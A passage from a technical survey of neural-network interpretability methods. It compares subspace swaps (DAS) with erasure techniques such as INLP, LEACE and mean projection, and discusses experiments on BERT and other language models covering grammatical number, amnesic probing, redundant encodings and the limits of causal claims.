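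The proposed remedies come from the older debate about probes. Researchers can adapt Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, report accuracy alongside the map's complexity, or use a description-length measure, which penalizes maps that need a lot of information to specify. Sutter and colleagues point out that none of these settled that debate, and they see no principled way to choose the right level of complexity.

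Their results suggest that the usual comparison with an untrained network is useful here. For the largest Pythia model they tested, an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map approached a perfect score only at the end, roughly following the model's progress on the task. Only the linear score was therefore informative about what the model had learned.

Linear maps can also produce spurious alignments. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks, it could not raise accuracy in small ones, but it succeeded increasingly well as they made the hidden layer far larger than the 16-number input. A large enough random network contains many accidental mechanisms that the search can find.

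Allowing only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. So far, this seems to be a minor limitation for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations but reports no known case of a causal variable encoded that way in a large pretrained language model. However, most searches have covered only linear encodings, which weakens this evidence.

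Another advantage of linear subspaces is that the experimenter can compare the size of an edit with the changes ordinary swaps produce, and so notice when an intervention pushes the network unusually far. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) gives this as a reason for using only linear subspaces.

### How the methods rank

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods on the same tasks, with fixed pairs of base and source inputs. One part measures how well each method finds a subspace or set of features that behaves like a given variable. DAS did best on this part. Sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set, did no better than plain neurons.

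DAS has an advantage on this benchmark because it trains directly on the outcome of swaps, which is also what the benchmark scores. A sparse autoencoder trains without any information about which variable the experimenter wants to find. The ranking is good evidence that supervision helps to find a known variable, but it doesn't show that DAS avoids dormant pathways. The benchmark guards against overfitting with a private test set, which for name completion contains names and objects absent from the public data.

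It compares four language models, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, all of which are decoders. The advantage of DAS over single neurons probably extends to encoders, since DAS also did better in the [CLS] experiment on BERT. It is less clear how well swapping a subspace at one position would work when two-sided attention has already copied the variable to other words, as Hao and Linzen found for grammatical number.

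Subspace swaps on encoders still seem rare. Repeating the MoNLI search with nouns that were not used to fit the rotation, and on an untrained BERT as well as the trained one, would address the two biggest doubts about the perfect score.

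## How swaps compare with tests that remove information

Researchers use both swaps and removal tests to find out whether a network uses the information it encodes. A swap changes a property's value inside the network, while a removal test deletes the property from the activations and measures how much worse the network performs. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same site.

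### Deleting a direction

Suppose a linear probe with weight vector $w$ reads grammatical number from a token's vector $h$. To delete the direction it reads, the experimenter computes

$$h' = h - \frac{w w^{\top}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,h$$

In the previous section's two-neuron example, the vector $(-7, -1)$ has a number coordinate of −5 (singular) and an identity coordinate of 5. Deleting the number direction gives $(-4, 3)$, which has a number coordinate of 0 and the same identity coordinate. A swap with the plural source would set the number coordinate to 5 instead. Deletion is therefore a subspace swap that always inserts zero.

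One deletion is rarely enough. As *Null It Out* (2020) explains, several directions can each carry part of a property, so a new classifier can often still recover it. The paper's method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats the deletion:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Delete the directions the classifier relies on, which projects the vectors onto its nullspace.
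3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, and stop when it does no better than guessing the most common class.

Each round deletes one direction for a property with two values and up to 41 for a property with 41 classes. At that rate, 20 rounds would delete 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of a BERT-base vector.

A newer method, LEACE, needs no rounds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives its formula as

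$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales the vectors so that all directions vary equally and independently. $P$ then picks out the directions that covary with the property, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values there is at most one such direction, and the formula becomes

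$$r(h) = h - \frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{+}(h-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{+}d}\; d$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two class averages. Each vector moves along the line that joins the averages, and afterwards the averages coincide. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vector. Among all methods of this form that give the same guarantee, LEACE changes the vectors least. The guarantee doesn't cover information that the network encodes non-linearly.

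*LEACE* (2023) points out that the method needs labels only for fitting, so it also works on unlabelled text. If labels are available, a more precise version subtracts each vector's class average and adds the overall average.

Mean projection, a simpler alternative, removes one direction per class, from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one such projection prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the similarities between other words less.

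### Deleting a component

Researchers can also ablate, or disable, a whole neuron or attention head. Zero ablation does this by setting its output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. For a neuron whose output normally ranges from 4 to 6, zero would be an extreme value.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate average for each token position from 20,000 samples. It also describes inserting whichever constant harms the model's performance least, and copying the activation from a randomly chosen input. This last method, resample ablation, is an interchange intervention with a random source.

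According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen texts. The choice of texts therefore determines what the test removes. Averaging over singular and plural sentences blurs grammatical number, but averaging over plural sentences alone inserts "plural", which makes the test more like a swap.

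### One variable with two copies

A toy network shows how the methods differ. Two sites, $a$ and $b$, both carry the same variable, which is either +1 or −1. One version of the network outputs $a + b$ and another outputs the larger of the two. Deleting a site sets it to 0, and swapping it reverses its sign:

| Change | $a+b$, both sites +1 | $\max(a,b)$, both sites +1 | $\max(a,b)$, both sites −1 |
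|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Delete $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap both | −2 | −1 | 1 |

In the sum, a swap moves the output twice as far as a deletion. If a positive output means "are" and a negative one means "is", deleting both copies brings the output to zero, which favors neither verb, while swapping both reverses its sign and so changes the verb.

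In the middle column, $b$ is a spare copy. Neither deleting nor swapping $a$ has any effect, although the network's output depends entirely on the variable that $a$ carries. In the last column, changing $a$ alone changes the output. A null result can therefore depend on the base input.

The example also separates three questions that researchers easily confuse: whether the network needs the information at a site, whether changing the site is enough to change the output, and whether the output changes to the answer a proposed algorithm predicts. Researchers can test the first by deleting the information and checking whether the output gets worse. They can test the other two by giving the site a different value. In the example, the sum is normally always 2 or −2. Swapping $a$ alone has a large effect, but it produces 0, which the network never normally outputs. An algorithm in which $a$ alone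 holds the variable predicts −2, so this result contradicts it. Swapping both sites does produce −2.

### Amnesic probing of BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test what BERT needs to predict words. They deleted one linguistic property at a time from its last-layer vectors and passed the altered vectors to its output layer. In their main comparison the words were visible to BERT, so it predicted about 94% of them correctly before any deletion.

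They added two controls. One deleted the same number of random directions, to measure the damage that any deletion of that size would do. The other gave the correct label for the property back to the model and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could account for the damage. (All figures except the direction counts are percentages.)

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion | After returning the label |
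|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but deleting the boundary information from the last layer didn't hurt word prediction. This is good evidence that BERT's output layer doesn't need everything a probe can find, though it doesn't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words and deleted the boundary information from earlier layers, deletions in layers 5 to 7 hurt word prediction most.

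Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance (a rank correlation of about 0.09 in size, $p$ = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Properties with more deleted directions also always had larger drops in word prediction, and the number of deleted directions ranged from 22 to 738. Subtracting the drop caused by deleting random directions raises the correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.6. Elazar and colleagues warn against using the drops to rank properties by importance.

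The effect of the deletion is clearer for masked words. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times after it. One would expect these errors if the deletion had removed information about word categories.

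The masked test was uninformative for grammatical relations. INLP deleted 820 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and accuracy was 4.7% whether the deleted directions were chosen by INLP or at random.

### How much of the damage was collateral

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on visible words with more precise deletion methods. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after deleting the property, followed by accuracy after deleting as many random directions:

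| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

All three methods reduced the accuracy of newly trained probes to roughly chance, but INLP had to remove up to 779 directions, while the others removed at most 45. For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the properties. For grammatical relations, INLP reduced accuracy by 87 points and LEACE by only 7, so most of INLP's drop probably came from removing other information.

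BERT still seems to use these properties, though much less than the original figures suggested. Deleting a property with mean projection or LEACE always did more harm than random deletion, and restoring the label brought accuracy back to between 96.6% and 96.8%.

### Where BERT needs grammatical number

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Karim Lasri and colleagues applied INLP to a task that BERT can't solve without the deleted property. They deleted number from either the subject noun or the masked verb, one layer at a time, and tested whether BERT still preferred the right verb form in sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

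| Layer | Deleted at the noun | Deleted at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Deleting random directions had almost no effect, apart from a loss of up to 6 points at the embeddings. The largest losses are close to the most that deletion should cause, because a model with no information about number could still guess. In one test set drawn from the same data, about 70% of the subjects are singular, so always choosing the singular would be right that often.

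Layers 7 and 8 look much like the toy network with a spare copy. BERT must still have the subject's number somewhere to choose the verb, but deleting it at the noun lowers the score by only 9 points in layer 7 and 4 in layer 8, and deleting it at the masked verb doesn't lower the score at all. Hao and Linzen's much larger effect in layer 8 comes partly from changing every position at once, and partly from reversing the property instead of deleting it.

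Other words carry some of the information. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the masked verb to the subject across a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points at most. Blocking attention from every word to the subject lowered accuracy by up to 40 points. Blocking attention in any single layer had almost no effect, so BERT seems able to pass the information on at several layers.

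They also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Directions learned from nouns had little effect at the masked verb, and those learned from verbs had little effect at the noun. Removal tests, like some of Hao and Linzen's reversals, can therefore fail because they use directions learned from the wrong word.

### Scoring deletions and reversals on BERT

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared methods that delete a property with methods that push it towards its opposite value. They tested the methods on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", changing how the subject's number is encoded at [MASK]. The intervention has to change the encoded number of "boy" but leave that of "keys" unchanged.

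They trained separate validation probes to check both requirements. Completeness measures how close the probe's output for the subject comes to its target. After a reversal, the target is certainty about the opposite number:

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^{*})$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the probe's distribution over singular and plural, $P^{*}$ is the target distribution, and $\delta$ is the total variation distance between them. After a deletion, the target is an even split, and the formula doubles the distance so that scores still run from 0 to 1. Selectivity measures how little the probe's output for "keys" changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method can't score well by doing nothing.

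These are the results in the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses along linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses using a non-linear probe's gradients | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Same | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Same | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
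| INLP | Deletes linear directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes linear directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. Both deletion methods came last in nearly every layer. AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so the difference in their reliability comes from what they do with the directions they get from those classifiers.

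Canby and colleagues conclude that deletion may not be an effective way to study what a model uses, whereas Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' probes could recover almost nothing after deletion. These results seem to conflict because the two studies tested different things. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues trained new probes on the altered vectors, which tests whether any linear information remains. Canby and colleagues used probes trained only on natural vectors. A completeness of 0.33 means that these probes still gave one of the two forms a probability of about 83% on average. The deletion would also score 0.33 if a probe gave "singular" a probability of 83% for every altered vector, even though the vectors would then carry no information about number.

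Canby and colleagues recognise that the probes may simply be receiving vectors unlike those they were trained on. They defend keeping the probes frozen on the grounds that BERT's later layers are frozen too. Their test is arguably more relevant for predicting how BERT will behave, but retraining the probe is better for deciding whether information is left.

They also cite the larger drops in accuracy from the more reliable methods as support for their measure. BERT originally chose the right verb in 98.6% of the sentences, and AlterRep reduced that to nearly zero at most settings. Part of this difference follows from the design, as in the toy network, because a perfect reversal should make every answer wrong, while a perfect deletion should only make BERT guess.

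Like AlterRep, the other five methods don't copy values from a source sentence, so these scores don't show how a true swap would compare.

### Deletion in inference models

The most puzzling results come from natural language inference. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, used a dataset much like MoNLI. Each answer depends on two features, the relation between the phrases that differ and whether the context reverses the inference. They applied INLP to the last-layer [CLS] vector, the only vector that reaches the classifier.

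They also tried deleting both features together, and even deleting the correct answer itself. These are the results for the two RoBERTa models that did best on the task, at about 80% accuracy:

| Deleted | First model: probe accuracy | First model: change in inference accuracy | Second model: probe accuracy | Second model: change in inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 80.6 → 40.2 | +0.1 | 62.7 → 26.2 | +0.1 |
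| Context | 87.7 → 41.4 | −0.1 | 89.8 → 46.5 | 0.0 |
| Both | 64.5 → 20.5 | +0.3 | 57.6 → 8.1 | −1.7 |
| Correct answer | 78.1 → 40.6 | −1.6 | 82.8 → 57.9 | −16.5 |

Rozanova and colleagues conclude that if performance doesn't drop when a feature is removed, this cannot show that the model ignores the feature. If it could, the first model would have to produce the answer without using the relation, the context or the answer itself. They suspect that INLP removes too few directions from a large vector that stores the same information many times.

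Redundancy alone can't explain the last row, though. The paper describes the final classifier as linear, and a linear classifier that still gets 78% of answers right would itself be a successful probe for the answer, so INLP should have found and deleted its directions. One possible explanation is that the classifier normally supplied with RoBERTa has a hidden layer, so it may use information that linear probes miss. The later probes may also have been poor, since 8.1% accuracy is below chance for the combined feature, which has six possible values.

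The two BERT models in the study were right less than 51% of the time before deletion, so we can learn little from deletion about how they solve the task.

As an alternative, Rozanova and colleagues deleted everything except the directions that the probes had found. They call this mnestic probing. Inference accuracy rose steeply as they restored the directions for the answer or for both features, and almost as steeply for the relation. Restoring the directions for context raised accuracy little faster than restoring random directions. Mnestic probing tests whether a subspace is enough for the task, so redundancy elsewhere can't hide the subspace's contribution.

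However, it needs many random comparisons. In some draws, as few as three random directions were enough to match the full model's accuracy, while other draws did much worse. A researcher with a single random baseline could easily dismiss a feature that matters.

Geiger and colleagues' [CLS] swaps on MoNLI gave a much clearer result, but they used a different model and a subspace chosen because swapping it worked. The contrast suggests that deletion can miss information that influences the output, but a direct test would need both methods on the same model and layer.

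### Activations unlike any natural ones

Every method in this section can create internal states that no real input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues prove that neuron swaps eventually will. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the origin and so outside the disc. The same happens with every shape except a box aligned with the neuron axes.

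Deleting grammatical number also creates representations that no natural sentence has, because every English subject is singular or plural. If singular subjects cluster around −5 and plural ones around 5, deletion puts every sentence at 0.

An unnatural state is harmless if whatever is unusual about it doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which it isn't harmless. Inputs of class A activate hidden unit 1 or hidden unit 2, and inputs of class B activate neither. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changes the answer to A, as intended. For one of the two class B inputs, however, the answer changes only because hidden unit 3 becomes active, which never happens on natural inputs. The previous section raised the same concern about dormant pathways.

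In an extension of this network, an edit that looks successful in one context produces a third class in another. Testing an intervention in several contexts can catch such cases, but nobody can test every context.

For searches that learn a subspace, Grant and colleagues propose penalizing swaps that produce vectors far from natural ones with the same variable values. On a synthetic task, this penalty reduced a measure of the distance between natural and altered vectors from 0.032 to 0.007, and swap accuracy stayed above 99%. Subspaces learned this way also transferred better to new classes. They caution that reducing the distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

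### Damage to correlated properties

A probe trained to detect grammatical number may also rely on features that correlate with number in its training data. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that even in a setting designed to favour the intended property, the learned probe gave some weight to other features. Deleting the probe's directions therefore also deletes part of those features.

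Deleting random directions is only a partial check, because they are unlikely to contain the correlated features. Returning the label is a better check, and more precise methods such as LEACE reduce the problem itself. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also describes SPLINCE, which deletes a property while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label. SPLINCE is unsuitable for testing whether BERT uses number to choose a verb, because it would preserve the connection being tested.

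Swaps can also transfer correlated properties, but minimal pairs limit this because the properties that both sentences share stay largely unchanged. Deletion removes everything along a direction, including those shared properties.

### Redundant copies

A network may store a property twice, with the probe reading one copy and later layers reading the other. An edit guided by the probe then changes the wrong copy, and the property seems to be unused. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for such redundancy in BERT. They split its 768-number vectors after layer 4 into two halves and estimated how much information each half had about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree:

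| Model | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| BERT trained for question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| BERT trained for inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The values are in nats, a unit of information. If the halves held separate information, the whole vector in the first row would have 4.8 nats. Its estimate is much lower, so the halves must overlap a great deal. The size of the overlap is uncertain because the method estimates lower bounds, and it may underestimate the information in the whole vector by more than it does for the halves.

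Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of a probe's input at each training step so that the probe would learn to use every copy of the information. They tested it on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog [MASK] tall". The verb is plural if the girl and the dog are both tall, and singular if only the dog is. Pushing the vectors towards one reading with an ordinary probe for tree depth had little or no effect on the verb BERT predicted. The effect was much larger when 40% of the probe's input was hidden during training. They also found signs that some fine-tuned models use syntax, where the earlier method had found none.

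INLP can remove some redundant copies of information within a vector, because each new classifier can find a copy that the last one missed. It doesn't remove copies at other words unless the experimenter deletes those too. Later layers may also restore deleted information. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part-of-speech information for visible words from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

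Swaps at a single site have the same limits, and for both methods the natural remedy is to change several sites together.

### What each result supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the property | The site encodes it | Whether later layers use it |
| Deletion does more harm than random deletion, and returning the property repairs it | The output depended on that information | Which value leads to which answer |
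| Deletion at one site does no harm | The network can manage without that copy | Whether it normally uses the copy |
| Keeping only one subspace preserves accuracy | The subspace holds enough for the task | Whether the intact network relies on it |
| A swap moves the output | The site can steer the output | What the site represents, and whether other sites can do the same |
| Swaps produce the predicted outputs on new examples | The site behaves like the variable in the algorithm | Whether another algorithm fits, or the swap uses an unnatural pathway |

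Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association, which is all a probe provides. The middle rung is intervention, which shows how changing a site affects the output on average over the tested inputs. The top rung is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on one particular input under a different intervention.

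They argue that a successful swap shows only that a site is sufficient to shift the output. It doesn't show that the network needs the site, or that the site is the only mechanism. A claim that the network needs a site also has to specify what stays fixed elsewhere. For example, in the toy network that outputs the larger of two values, deleting $a$ has no effect while $b$ holds +1, but changes the output from 1 to 0 if $b$ has already been set to 0.

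Joshi and colleagues claim that counterfactuals are mostly unverifiable. Vig and colleagues point out that anyone can rerun a frozen network on the same sentence, but this doesn't contradict the claim, because rerunning can't show whether a change altered only the intended property. As a practical step towards stronger claims, Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda also advise.

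In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A typical example described a swap result with the word "encodes" or as "the circuit" for a behaviour. They attribute this mostly to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable experiments, and some authors may have intended the weaker meaning.
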